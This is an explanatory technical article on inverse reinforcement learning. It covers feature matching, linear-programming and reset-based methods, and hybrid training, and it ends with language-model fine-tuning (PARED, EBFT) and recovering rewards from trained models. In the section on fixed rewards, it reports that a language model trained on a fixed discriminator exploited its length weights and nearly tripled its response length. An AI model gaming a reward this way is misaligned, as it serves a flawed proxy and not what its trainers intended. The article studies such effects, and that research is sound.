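A learner with a map of the maze doesn't need a trillion attempts. It can start at the rewarded dead end and trace the route back to the entrance in 20 steps.

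Route planning on real roads has the same advantage. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, settles the best route from one point after another in order of cost and never has to revisit a decision. On a network like the one in the Pittsburgh taxi study, it would examine each of the 900,000 possible moves about once per destination, instead of sweeping through them hundreds of times. It requires every move to have a cost of zero or more. Without discounting, a positive reward for scenery could make it optimal to circle the same block forever. Swamy and colleagues also mention procedures from control theory that make the inner step efficient for some machines.

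*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applied this approach to a road network with 200 million states. Its final model predicted a driver's entire route correctly on 49.6% of trips worldwide, compared with 42.8% for a hand-designed rule based on travel time and penalties. Google can calculate the learned reward once for every stretch of road, store the results and answer each request with a fast graph search.

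However, a planner that took more computation was more accurate. In a smaller test on a set of metropolitan areas, with a simple linear reward, maximum margin planning got 42.4% of driving routes exactly right and the maximum-entropy method got 45.2%. Maximum margin planning needs only the single best route, which Dijkstra's algorithm supplies. The maximum-entropy method has to take all possible routes into account, and in its usual form it needs at least as many sweeps as there are road segments between the two most distant points on the map. At world scale, the features didn't fit into the fast memory needed for a single update of the reward, so the researchers divided the world into regions and trained a separate model for each.

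So a known map removes the need for exploration, but a big enough map makes computation the bottleneck again.

### Instability

Training can also become unstable as well as slow. In the three-road example, the learner's latest policy jumps from A to B to C as the weights change. These jumps do no harm in the 2004 loop, because it solves each problem from scratch and keeps every policy it finds.

Many later methods instead keep training the same neural network from round to round. When the reward changes, the network must unlearn part of what it just learned. Ren and colleagues point out that the best policy can vary wildly between rounds, and that small policy updates don't fully solve the problem. They followed one such method through its first 100,000 interactions. As the learner slowly improved under one reward, the next reward reflected a new difference between the learner and the expert,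 and the gap between their scores widened again.

The problem has persisted through several generations of algorithms. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, describe the nested loop as a significant computational burden in high-dimensional environments. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, still call the time spent alternating between reward and policy a major bottleneck, and add that the alternation makes training harder to stabilise. A faster computer shortens each round but doesn't stop the reward from shifting. Stopping the inner step early saves computation and interactions, but the policy may still be adapting to one reward when the next one arrives.

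## How can the inner step be made cheaper or avoided?

The 2004 loop solves a full reinforcement learning problem in every round because it alternates between choosing the weights and choosing the policy. Some later methods choose both together. Others use the demonstrations to shorten the search for a policy, and one recovers a reward without training a learner first. Each has its own requirements, such as a complete table of transition probabilities or a record of the expert's actions.

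### One linear program

For problems small enough to list every state, Syed and colleagues removed the rounds in 2008. Their method, LPAL (linear programming apprenticeship learning), looks for an occupancy measure instead of a policy. Its unknowns are the expected discounted visits x(s, a) to each state and action, and a number L, the learner's smallest lead over the expert in any feature. As in Syed and Schapire's game, the reward weights are zero or more and add up to 1. The program is

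maximise L

subject to L ≤ Σ φᵢ(s, a) x(s, a) − μ_E,ᵢ for every feature i

Σₐ x(s, a) = P₀(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) P(s|s′, a′) for every state s

and x(s, a) ≥ 0

Here P₀(s) is the chance of starting in state s. The second condition is the same linear rule for discounted visits used to turn a mixture into a single policy, so the program covers every policy. As before, the learner recovers the policy by choosing actions in proportion to their visits.

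On the three roads, the discounted visits to each road equal the probability of choosing it, so the probabilities p_A, p_B and p_C fully describe a policy. For the driver who alternates between A and B, the feature conditions are L ≤ p_A + 0.6p_C − 0.5 and L ≤ p_B + 0.6p_C − 0.5. The solution is p_C = 1 and L = 0.1, which equals the value of the game.

A solver also reports a dual value for each condition, which measures how much L would rise if that condition were loosened slightly. The dual values for the feature conditions add up to 1 and are reward weights. In this example, any speed weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is a valid dual value, so the program also leaves the reward ambiguous.

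The same idea works when the designer doesn't know which features are good. In *Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning*, Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros (2021) keep the conditions on x but minimise the sum of the absolute differences between the learner's and the expert's feature expectations. Minimising the squared distance instead turns Abbeel and Ng's original goal into a single quadratic program.

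Syed and colleagues timed LPAL against three versions of the game algorithm, which differ in how they solve the inner step. Each method had to reach 95% of the expert's value on grids like Abbeel and Ng's. The expert was optimal, and its feature expectations were known exactly.

| Grid | Features | LPAL | Fastest game version | Slowest game version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 24 | 64 | 1.6 s | 10 s | 90 s |
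| 128 × 128 | 64 | 80 s | 308 s | 4,953 s |
| 256 × 256 | 64 | 589 s | 1,470 s | 29,989 s |
| 48 × 48 | 2,304 | 11 s | 1,128 s | 2,321 s |

LPAL is up to two orders of magnitude faster than the other methods, but its lead over the fastest alternative is that large only with thousands of features. With 64 features on the largest grid, it is 2.5 times as fast as that alternative. Two of the game versions slow down sharply as features are added, while LPAL's running time hardly changes.

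When the expert was far from optimal, LPAL improved on the expert less than the game algorithm did. With the three driving experts from Syed's test, LPAL's policies scored 7% to 15% more than the experts, compared with 19% to 39% for the game algorithm. The expert who drives at top speed helps explain the difference. No policy can beat that expert on speed, so L can't exceed zero. Every policy that drives as fast and does no worse on the other features reaches L = 0, so the program can return any of them, not just the safest.

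The bigger limitation is the number of states. The 128 by 128 grid needs 65,536 visit variables and 16,384 constraints on them, which an ordinary desktop computer could handle in 2008. A table of 10¹² states is too large, and the program also needs the transition probabilities for every state.

Kamoutsi and colleagues reduce the number of unknowns by writing x as a weighted sum of d fixed functions chosen by the designer. They replace the conditions with penalties for violating them, and estimate the direction of each update from one random state and one random state-action pair. The number of updates their guarantee requires depends on d, not on the number of states. However, the guarantee only compares the result with the best of those weighted sums, and it weakens if none of the good ones comes close to satisfying the conditions.

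### Starting from the expert's states

When a learner searches the tree maze by trial and error, nearly all of its attempts end in places the expert never visits. Swamy and colleagues avoid most of this search with expert resets, which start the learner in a state taken from a demonstration.

Their algorithm MMDP (moment matching by dynamic programming) works backwards in time and learns a separate policy for each step. For step t, it does the following:

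1. Put the learner in a state that the expert visited at step t.
2. Take a random action.
3. Follow the policies already learned for the later steps until the end, and record what happens.
4. After many such runs, choose the policy for step t that does best against the expert under the least favourable reward.

In the maze with 4 corridors at each junction and 20 steps, the learner starts at the expert's last junction and tries the four corridors until it finds the reward. It then moves back one junction, tries the four corridors there and follows the choice it has just learned. It repeats this until it reaches the entrance, which takes at most 80 attempts in total, the same maximum as in the tree that rewards every correct turn.

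The general bound on the number of interactions needed to learn one step's policy is proportional to T³|A|²/ε², up to a logarithmic factor, where ε is the permitted error. There are T policies to learn, so doubling the length of the task multiplies the total bound by about 16, whereas it squares the number of routes in the maze.

The drawback is that errors can build up as they do in behavioural cloning. If the average error in choosing the policies is ε, the learner's total shortfall can reach εT², and Swamy and colleagues prove that some tasks have a shortfall of that order.

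MMDP can still do better than cloning because it accounts for its own later mistakes. Suppose a track has three rows, the expert stays in the middle one, and the learner loses reward only in the bottom row. The learner's policy for step 2 sometimes slips down a row, and its later policies go straight. A cloned policy for step 1 stays in the middle like the expert, so if the learner slips at step 2, it loses reward for the rest of the task. MMDP tries each action at step 1, follows it with the faulty policy, and finds that moving up is safer because a slip then only returns the learner to the middle.

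Learning a separate policy for every step is impractical when a task lasts 1,000 steps, so NRMM (no-regret moment matching) learns a single policy. It picks a random time, starts the learner in a state the expert visited at that time, takes a random action and then follows the current policy to the end. It updates the policy on the data from all rounds so far, so that the policy doesn't change sharply with each new reward. NRMM's error can also grow with T².

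FILTER combines these resets with ordinary starts. With probability α, the learner starts in an expert state, and otherwise it practises on states that it reaches by itself. Setting α to 1 gives NRMM, and setting it to 0 gives more or less the usual method. The shortfall is at most

min( εT², ε_RL T )

where ε is the average error on the expert's states and ε_RL the average error per step from the usual start. This bound doesn't show that training on a mixture makes either error small, and Swamy and colleagues say that it is difficult to prove more.

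They tested FILTER with 25 demonstrations per task on simulated walking robots and on two versions of the maze for a four-legged robot. Cloning already matches the expert on the walking tasks with that much data, so they made those tasks harder by sometimes replacing the learner's action with a random one. On four of the five tasks, FILTER found strong policies much faster than the standard method and also outperformed cloning. An α of 0.5 worked better than 1 for walking, while 1 worked best in the mazes, where exploration is harder.

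Ren and colleagues, some of whom also worked on FILTER, later explained that its strongest maze results had added expert data to training as well as using resets. When they ran FILTER without that addition, it scored zero, so the maze results are not evidence for resets alone. Resets also require a simulator that can start in any chosen state. Many simulators can do this, but a real car can't start at 25 metres per second in the middle lane with a lorry just ahead.

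### Adding expert data to the learner's experience

The learner can also train on the expert's states without visiting them. Many reinforcement learning algorithms store past transitions in a replay buffer and train on random batches from it. A critic estimates the value Q(s, a) of each action, and an actor learns to choose actions with high estimated values. The standard loop fills the buffer only with the learner's own transitions.

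Wu and Choudhury make two changes, which they call expert bootstrapping. The simpler one takes half of each training batch from the demonstrations. The reward for these transitions comes from the current weights or reward network, so the learner trains on rewarding states before it can reach them.

The other change concerns the critic's targets. After a transition to state s′, the critic normally estimates the value of s′ from the action the actor would choose there. Early in training, that action may be poor even though the expert's next action is on record. Wu and Choudhury therefore use a soft maximum of the two:

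V(s′) = α log( e^(Q(s′, a_E)/α) + e^(Q(s′, a_π)/α) )

Here a_E is the expert's action, a_π is the actor's, and α controls how soft the maximum is. If the critic assigns a value of 10 to the expert's action and 2 to the actor's, then with α = 1 the result is just over 10, so a weak actor no longer lowers the estimated value of a good state. The actor's action stays in the formula because the critic sometimes overrates an action, and training can reveal the error only by using that action.

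The next table shows how many training iterations it takes to reach 70% of the expert's score on four simulated robots. Each iteration includes 5,000 steps of policy training, and the results are averages over five runs.

| Robot | Maximum-entropy baseline | Expert data in batches | Both changes | Speed-up from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 126 | 83 | 7 | 18 times |
| HalfCheetah | 245 | 234 | 115 | 2.1 times |
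| Walker2d | 296 | 160 | 88 | 3.4 times |
| Ant | 242 | 129 | 93 | 2.6 times |

The 18-fold gain on Hopper is an outlier. On HalfCheetah, adding expert data to the batches makes almost no difference without also using the better targets. The changes also helped several related algorithms, with one exception on Walker2d. There, the learner got closer to the expert by that algorithm's own distance measure, but its score didn't improve much.

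Wu and Choudhury contrast expert bootstrapping with SQIL, an earlier method that also trains on expert transitions but gives them a reward of 1 and all others a reward of 0. SQIL is simpler but doesn't produce a reward that another robot could use, while expert bootstrapping returns both a policy and a learned reward.

Ren and colleagues give a theoretical analysis of this kind of training, which they call hybrid inverse reinforcement learning. Their algorithm HyPE trains the critic on a mixture of the learner's and the expert's transitions. Under strong assumptions about the environment and the critic, the part of the learner's shortfall caused by the inner step is at most a constant times T²/√M after M inner updates. About T² updates therefore keep that part from growing faster than linearly in T. The learner never needs to be reset to an arbitrary state.

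HyPER, the model-based version, also learns to predict the next state from a state and an action. The learner can then practise inside this model, where it can freely reset to expert states. It uses the real environment only to test its policy and collect data for the model. This suits a home robot with several tasks in the same kitchen, because the tasks can share one model. Errors in the model add to the learner's shortfall, and the bound on this extra loss grows with T².

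In tests on simulated walking robots, with 64 demonstrations and occasional random actions, HyPE and HyPER both approached the expert's score with fewer interactions than the other methods. HyPE had a million steps and HyPER 150,000. In a maze task with a four-legged robot, HyPE needed real resets to beat behavioural cloning. HyPER beat cloning without them, and reached cloning's score with about a tenth of the interaction that HyPE needed with resets.

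The gains from HyPE and expert bootstrapping depend on having the expert's actions as well as its states. A video of a drive would be enough for FILTER, but it wouldn't show the steering commands that the other two methods use.

### Moving the policy and the weights together

When the learner compares the expert with only its current policy, the best separating weights point from the policy's feature expectations to the expert's, as in round 1 of the max-margin loop:

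w = (μ_E − μ(π)) / ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖

The learner therefore doesn't need to search for a reward. If its policy depends smoothly on a list of parameters θ, such as the connection strengths in a neural network, it can reduce the distance directly. The gradient is

∇‖μ_E − μ(θ)‖ = −∇( w·μ(θ) ), with w held fixed on the right

A small step that improves the policy under the current weights also moves the policy's feature expectations towards the expert's. The learner takes that step, recalculates the weights and repeats, without finding the best policy for any one reward.

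Suppose the expert takes C, and the learner takes A on 80% of trips and B and C on 10% each. The learner's feature expectations are (0.86, 0.16), and subtracting them from the expert's gives (−0.26, 0.44). With these values as the reward weights, A scores −0.26, B scores 0.44 and C scores 0.11, so the update moves probability away from A. As A becomes less common, the weight on speed turns positive. C then has the highest score, and its share grows until the learner matches the expert.

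Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016) developed this into two algorithms in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*. The simpler one, IM-REINFORCE, takes ordinary gradient steps. The other, IM-TRPO, limits how much the policy's action probabilities can change in one update, which makes training more stable.

Because feature expectations are not a linear function of a network's parameters, these methods are only guaranteed to reach a local optimum, where no small change to the parameters helps. Ho and colleagues checked how much this mattered by comparing IM-REINFORCE with LPAL, which finds the global optimum. On 64 by 64 grids, IM-REINFORCE's policies performed at least 98% as well as LPAL's. On a grid with 65,536 states, IM-REINFORCE took about four minutes, while LPAL took ten on average. For this comparison, IM-REINFORCE calculated its gradients exactly from the transition probabilities.

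IM-TRPO doesn't need those probabilities. On a driving task with 610 sensor readings as input, it imitated three human driving styles recognisably, but not always closely. For example, the human "evasive" driver averaged 149.5 km/h, while the learner averaged 110.4 km/h.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in the same year, replaces the weighted sum of features with a discriminator, which allows much more flexible rewards. Training alternates between small updates to the discriminator and small updates to the policy. Kamoutsi and colleagues note, however, that neither GAIL nor the two earlier algorithms guarantee the quality of the trained solution.

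Small updates don't remove the need to explore either. Ren and colleagues point out that even if the discriminator always supplied the true reward, the learner would still have to find a good policy for it. In the tree maze, every failed attempt scores zero, so the estimated gradient gives the learner no direction.

Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, return to the simple formula for the weights and combine it with a critic that doesn't depend on them. Their method learns successor features, ψ(s, a), which are the expected discounted feature totals that follow from taking action a in state s. The network learns them from single transitions, using the target

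φ(s) + γψ(s′, a′)

The network learns ψ(s, a) by the usual rule for learning values, with a list of features in place of the reward. The value of an action under any weights w is then w·ψ(s, a). When the weights change, an ordinary critic has to relearn its values, whereas this one only has to recompute the weighted sum. The network still has to keep learning as the policy changes, but the policy and weights can be updated together in a single reinforcement learning run.

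The method also learns the features, so the designer doesn't have to choose them. Of the six options, features from a network trained to predict the next state worked best. Jain and colleagues expect such features to be rich enough to express the expert's reward, but they can't guarantee it. If the features are not rich enough, a policy can match the expert on all of them and still earn less reward, as with any incomplete set of features.

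The method was tested on ten simulated control tasks, such as walking and running, with one demonstration per task and no record of the expert's actions. After a million steps, its average score, scaled between a random policy and the expert, was 16% higher than that of its competitors, which included behavioural cloning and another non-adversarial method that both had access to the expert's actions. Switching to a weaker underlying reinforcement learning algorithm hardly affected its results but made the adversarial methods considerably worse.

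The method doesn't produce a reusable reward, because its weights shrink to zero when the feature expectations match exactly, like those of the projection method. Scaling the weights to length 1 doesn't help, since a zero vector has no direction. Jain and colleagues also acknowledge that the method doesn't solve the exploration problem in theory, and suggest adding expert resets or hybrid training.

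### Recovering a reward without the loop

Chen and colleagues derive a reward from the expert's actions. Their method, LFIRL (loop-free inverse reinforcement learning), first trains a diffusion policy, a model that generates an action by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps. To remove the noise, the model must learn which direction to move a slightly wrong action to make it more like the expert's. This direction is given by the gradient of log π_E(a|s) with respect to the action.

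Under the maximum-entropy model, log π_E(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), apart from a scaling constant. V doesn't depend on the action, so the slope of log π_E is also the slope of Q. This links the demonstrations to the expert's values without a learner to compare them with. LFIRL then has three stages:

1. Train a network for Q whose slopes match those of the diffusion policy, and calculate V from it as a soft maximum over actions. An extra term in the training makes the expert's action score higher than slightly altered versions of it.
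2. Choose a correction b(s) for each state. Slopes show how actions in the same state compare, but they don't show how much the state itself is worth.
3. Calculate the reward as r = Q(s, a) − γV(s′) and train a network to reproduce it.

Reward shaping makes the correction in stage 2 ambiguous. Adding b(s) to Q and V changes the reward by b(s) − γb(s′), which is a shaping term, so the right b can't be determined from the expert's actions. Chen and colleagues choose a correction that keeps the rewards small and gives a value of zero to states where the task has ended. This convention is reasonable, but it can lead to the wrong reward for a new environment.

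In tests on three mazes and three manipulation tasks, LFIRL took 0.43 to 1.87 hours per task, including the time to train the diffusion policy. That was about 1.7 to 3.2 times as fast as the fastest of the eight other methods on each task. The slowest method on all six tasks was a maximum-likelihood method that already takes small policy steps in a single loop, so merging the loops doesn't by itself make training fast. LFIRL's rewards also had the highest average correlation with the true ones, at 0.77 compared with 0.69 for the next best method.

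LFIRL returns only a reward, not a policy. To test the reward on the mazes and the kitchen task, the researchers ran reinforcement learning once afterwards, and the reported times don't appear to include this. One run on a fixed reward is still much simpler than a run in every round. LFIRL itself needs no live interaction, but it uses recorded transitions from a simple reference policy, such as one that acts at random.

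LFIRL assumes that the expert is soft-optimal, meaning its choices vary exactly as the maximum-entropy model predicts. A driver who avoids a good road out of habit would look like one who dislikes it. LFIRL also needs continuous actions, because there is no slope between discrete choices such as turning onto road A or road B. It works best with many demonstrations, and its results got worse when the researchers kept only half or a quarter of them.

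*Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a related approach that learns a score directly from expert data, without policy search. The score is higher for states that resemble the expert's and changes smoothly between states. However, a state can resemble the expert's without achieving what the expert wants.

### Which methods return a reusable reward?

The methods differ in what they need and in what they leave behind.

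| Method | Needs besides demonstrations | Uses expert's actions | Returns a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPAL | All states and transition probabilities | No, if features depend only on states | As prices |
| FILTER | Simulator that can start in any state | No | Yes |
| Expert bootstrapping, HyPE | World or ordinary simulator | Yes | Yes |
| HyPER | World or simulator, and an accurate learned model | Yes | Yes |
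| Successor feature matching | World or ordinary simulator | No | No |
| LFIRL | Recorded transitions from a reference policy | Yes | Yes, without a policy for it |

No experiment compares all of these methods. The reported gains are measured in seconds, training iterations, interactions or final scores, and against different competing methods. Chen and colleagues mention FILTER, hybrid training and successor feature matching but don't time them. Some of the methods also work together, as HyPE and expert resets did in the maze.

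A returned reward is not always safe to reuse, because with FILTER and the hybrid methods the expert may not be optimal under the last reward. In the earlier example where a less accurate solver returns C in round 1, the loop ends with weights of (−0.55, 0.83), and anyone who later planned a route with those weights would take road B. If its model of the expert is right, LFIRL avoids this problem by constructing a reward under which the expert's behaviour is optimal.

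## How is feature matching used with language models?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) treats the model as a policy in an MDP. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the text with that token added.

The demonstrations are good responses to a set of prompts. Developers usually train a model on them by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches the model to predict each token of a demonstration from the text before it. This is behavioural cloning, and it has the same weakness as in driving, because the model learns only to continue the expert's text but has to continue its own when it is used. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that inverse reinforcement learning can share SFT's objective of making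 the demonstrations likely, while also requiring the policy to be optimal for some reward.

For feature matching, a prompt and its response together form the trajectory. If the features describe the whole response, as length does, there is only one step, so no discounting is needed. The expert's feature expectations are then the average feature values over the demonstrations.

### Eight features and a discriminator

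Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, introduce PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations). It measures eight features of each response:

- helpfulness and harmlessness, which another language model, Gemma 3 27B, scores from 1 to 10
- the shares of five topics, which a standard text-analysis method derives from the words used
- length, in tokens divided by 2,048

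A discriminator then estimates the probability D that a response is a demonstration and not one of the model's own:

D = 1/(1 + e^(−(v·P + b)))

reward = log D

P contains the eight features, their squares and the 28 products of two different features. Fitting the discriminator means choosing the 44 weights in v and the constant b.

Wiliński and colleagues show that the best discriminator of this kind can do no better than guessing exactly when the demonstrations and the model's responses have the same average for every entry in P. PARED is therefore feature matching with a longer list of features. The added squares and products can have different averages even when the plain averages match. In the four-road world, an expert on road D and a coin toss between A and B had the same totals, but the average squared speed is 0.25 for D and 0.5 for the coin toss.

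Training alternates between the discriminator and the model. The model writes a batch of responses, PARED refits the discriminator, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the model slightly to raise log D, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Each refit puts half the weight on the initial data and half on responses from the last 30 steps and their matching demonstrations. Keeping old responses in the training data plays much the same role as the growing list of policies in the 2004 loop.

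### Does it improve the responses?

In the main experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 demonstrations by answering 2,000 prompts twice, once for an adult and once for a child. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model, learned to write for both audiences, with a separate discriminator for each. Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared the trained model's responses with those of the original Qwen model on 400 new prompts per audience. It judged every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as ties, which the win rates exclude.

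| Training | Adult | Child | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 71.9% | 85.8% | 79.0% |
| PARED | 75.3% | 68.7% | 72.1% |
| Evaluator's scores as reward | 75.4% | 69.3% | 72.4% |
| SFT, then PARED | 80.1% | 91.5% | 85.8% |
| SFT, then DPO | 75.9% | 87.9% | 82.0% |
| SFT, then evaluator's scores | 68.6% | 79.0% | 73.8% |

Adding PARED after SFT raises the win rate from 79.0% to 85.8%, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. PARED's lead over DPO, which trains directly on pairs of better and worse responses, is less certain. The intervals don't account for variation between training runs.

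The rows for the evaluator's scores show a control that rewards the average of Gemma's helpfulness and harmlessness scores, without a discriminator. Starting from the original model, this control does as well as PARED, so learning from the demonstrations added nothing measurable there. Starting from the SFT model, the same reward makes the model worse while PARED makes it better, which suggests that the demonstrations help to set the right balance between features.

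The results are weaker on another model, Gemma 3 4B. With the same demonstrations, its win rate was 50.1% after SFT, 51.7% after PARED alone and 61.8% after both. Nearly all of that gain came from the child audience. Using the evaluator's scores as a simple reward after SFT, in place of the learned reward, gave a much higher win rate of 75.9%. When Qwen learned from 4,000 demonstrations by DeepSeek-V3.2 on a different set of prompts, UltraFeedback, PARED alone had the highest win rate, at 71.7%, compared with 66.6% for SFT followed by PARED and 56.1% for SFT alone.

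PARED may be most useful when demonstrations are scarce. With only 500 demonstrations, SFT reached 57.9%, while PARED reached about 65% whether or not SFT was run first.

### Did the features match?

Wiliński and colleagues also used the squared maximum mean discrepancy to compare the distribution of the eight features in the demonstrations with their distribution in the model's responses. This distance is zero when the two distributions are the same. The table gives its value at the start of PARED training and at the last measurement.

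| Model and prompts | Starting from the original model | Starting after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, main prompts | 0.0650 → 0.0199 | 0.0075 → 0.0236 |
| Qwen, UltraFeedback | 0.0280 → 0.0062 | 0.0073 → 0.0112 |
| Gemma, main prompts | 0.1543 → 0.1384 | 0.0047 → 0.0079 |

When training started from the original model, the distance shrank by 69% and 78% for Qwen but by 10% for Gemma. When it started from the SFT model, the distance grew in all three cases, although the win rates rose. The 2004 argument that matching the expert's features is enough to match its performance therefore can't explain the best result in the experiment. Some of the gain may come from bias in the judge, which Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge may favour certain styles or lengths. Training after SFT moved Qwen's responses further from the demonstrations in length.

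Despite the paper's title, language models wrote all the demonstrations. They also supplied two of the features and the verdicts. Wiliński and colleagues chose models from different families to reduce the risk of a model favouring its own style, but people might still rank the responses differently.

A discriminator can also succeed by recognising which model wrote a response. One version had to distinguish GPT-5.1's demonstrations from GPT-OSS-20B's responses, and it scored a random demonstration above a random response 87.5% of the time. When GPT-5.1 wrote both the demonstrations and the responses, with the demonstration instructions used only for the former, this figure fell to 67.6%. That may help explain why the discriminator was only modestly useful for choosing among responses by one model. The response it scored highest out of 16 from GPT-OSS-20B beat a random alternative in 58.2%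 of the decided comparisons. Another likely reason, according to Wiliński and colleagues, is that the 16 responses were often very similar.

### What happens when the reward stays fixed?

PARED's discriminator takes little compute to refit, but Wiliński and colleagues also tried fitting it once and then training Qwen on the fixed reward after SFT. The fixed discriminator had positive weights on length and squared length for both audiences, and the model exploited them. Its average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532.

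After training, the discriminator rated a demonstration as more expert-like than one of the model's responses only about 8% of the time. But the trained model's win rate over the original model was 58.1%, well below the 79.0% from SFT alone.

With refitting, the average length ended at 648 tokens and the win rate was 85.8%. Once the model's responses become too long, length no longer indicates that a response is a demonstration, so the next discriminator can lower the weight on length or reverse its sign.

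The three-road run shows the same problem on a small scale. The round 1 weights give road B the highest reward, even though B is as far from the expert as A, so a learner that kept this reward would keep choosing B.

A fixed reward doesn't always fail this way. When Wiliński and colleagues removed length from the features, the win rates after SFT were 83.7% with a fixed discriminator and 84.6% with refitting. When they started from the original model, response length didn't grow out of control even with a fixed discriminator that included length, and a direct comparison of the fixed and refitted versions was inconclusive. However, someone has to notice the problem before they can remove the feature causing it, whereas refitting corrected the problem automatically.

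### Matching activations without a discriminator

PARED can match only the properties its designer has named. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun et al., 2026) instead takes features from inside a language model. Its method, energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT), makes a frozen copy of the model before training. It feeds each prompt and response through the copy and records the activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes, at a quarter, half and three quarters of its depth. EBFT joins these activations into one feature list φ.

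For each prompt, the model writes n responses, and EBFT compares them with a reference response from the training data. In its basic form, the reward for response j is

rⱼ = 2φⱼ·(φ_ref − φ̄)

where φ̄ is the average feature list of the other n − 1 responses. The part with φ_ref rewards resemblance to the reference. The part with φ̄ penalises resemblance to the model's other responses, which keeps the model from writing the same thing every time.

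The brackets contain the projection method's weights, which are the target minus the current average. If the reference were road C and the other responses all took road A, the reward weights, including the factor of 2, would be (−0.8, 1.2), twice the projection method's round 1 weights of (−0.4, 0.6). EBFT needs no discriminator because subtraction gives the weights directly. It also computes separate weights for each prompt, so it aims to match the features on each prompt, not just on average.

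One reference is a noisy stand-in for all the good responses to a prompt, but this doesn't bias the training because it only adds a constant to the expected squared distance that doesn't depend on the model. Jelassi and colleagues also rescale the features so that a few strongly correlated ones don't dominate, and can mix in some ordinary SFT.

They compared EBFT with SFT and with reinforcement learning that rewards code for passing its tests. The table gives their best results for Qwen2.5-1.5B after training on programming questions. Cross-entropy measures how poorly a model predicts held-out reference answers, so lower is better.

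| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 16 attempts | Cross-entropy | Feature-matching loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 71.5% | 0.338 | 0.361 |
| SFT | 48.3% | 72.8% | 0.289 | 0.315 |
| Reward for passing tests | 53.5% | 75.2% | 0.774 | 0.442 |
| EBFT | 54.8% | 77.1% | 0.207 | 0.258 |

EBFT performed as well as the method trained on test results, without using the tests. It even achieved lower cross-entropy than SFT, which directly minimises cross-entropy. Training on test results helped the model solve more problems than SFT did, but made it much worse at predicting good answers.

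EBFT also works where there are no tests. After training on raw code, the model solved 54.8% of problems in one attempt, compared with 50.4% after SFT. But the feature-matching losses were almost identical, at 0.320 and 0.321, so a closer match doesn't explain this gain either. On translation, EBFT scored 0.725 on a standard quality measure, slightly higher than SFT's 0.717.

The features needn't come from a well-trained network. Replacing the frozen copy's weights with random ones made results only modestly worse, and using a larger network for the features made little difference. If a feature list is rich enough, two distributions of text with the same feature averages must be identical, whatever the individual features mean. This is convenient for training, but it means a person has nothing like PARED's length weight to inspect. EBFT also doesn't produce a reusable reward, because its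 weights depend on the prompt and the current model. Jelassi and colleagues have tested EBFT on models with up to seven billion parameters.

### Why the inner step is different for text

PARED and EBFT both need reinforcement learning, but each keeps training the same model as it updates the reward, rather than solving a new problem from scratch in every round.

Text forms a tree, like the maze with a trillion dead ends, because two responses that differ in one token never become the same text again. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ texts of 20 tokens, and a policy that started at random would almost never find a good one. But training starts from a model that already writes fluent and often sensible responses, so it mostly has to shift probability among responses the model can produce.

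The transitions are also known and deterministic, since adding a token to a text always gives the same longer text. The learner can easily return to any state. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) points out that one only has to feed the model a partial sentence and let it continue from there. Unlike a real car, a language model can therefore start in the middle of a demonstration. EBFT relies on this form of expert reset during training, when its model writes only eight tokens at a time from many points in the reference text. The improvement in feature matching still carried over to much longer responses.

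*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies resets to a model's own attempts at a problem. The method returns to an earlier point in the reasoning and samples the next step again, which helps show which steps contributed to a correct answer. Resets are harder for a model that sends emails or edits files, because restoring the text doesn't undo those actions.

Exploration is thus a smaller obstacle than in robotics, and most of the training time goes to generating responses. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites measurements in which generation took from about 70% to over 90% of each training step, with the highest shares for long outputs. The update cannot start until the slowest responses are finished. In *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026), generation took at least half of the training time even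 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

PARED's main runs had 1,250 updates with at least 64 responses each, or at least 80,000 in total. The 27-billion-parameter evaluator, nine times the size of the model being trained, scored every response for helpfulness and harmlessness. Fitting 44 weights and a constant takes very little time by comparison. The inner step still takes most of the compute, as it did in 2004, but it is now a single long run. SFT doesn't require generating responses, so Jelassi and colleagues recommend EBFT as a final stage after ordinary training.

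### Reconstructing the reward behind a trained model

Inverse reinforcement learning can also estimate the reward that shaped a trained model. Developers often train a model with a reward that approximates human judgements, and it is hard to tell from the outside what the model has learned to pursue.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two very small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to recover that reward with a max-margin method. The algorithm in the paper is the 2004 loop with partial texts as states. In the experiments, however, they fitted a single layer of weights on the model's activations so that non-toxic text scored higher than toxic text, and they penalized wrong orderings more heavily than they rewarded correct ones.

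The recovered rewards classified 84% and 89% of test sentences correctly, although the paper's abstract gives "up to 85%". The researchers then trained fresh copies of the models with these rewards. The smaller model's probability of producing a toxic continuation fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, about the same as the 6.7% reached with the true reward. Neither reward made much difference for the larger model. When the original training had gone badly, the smaller model's recovered reward raised toxicity to 16.5%.

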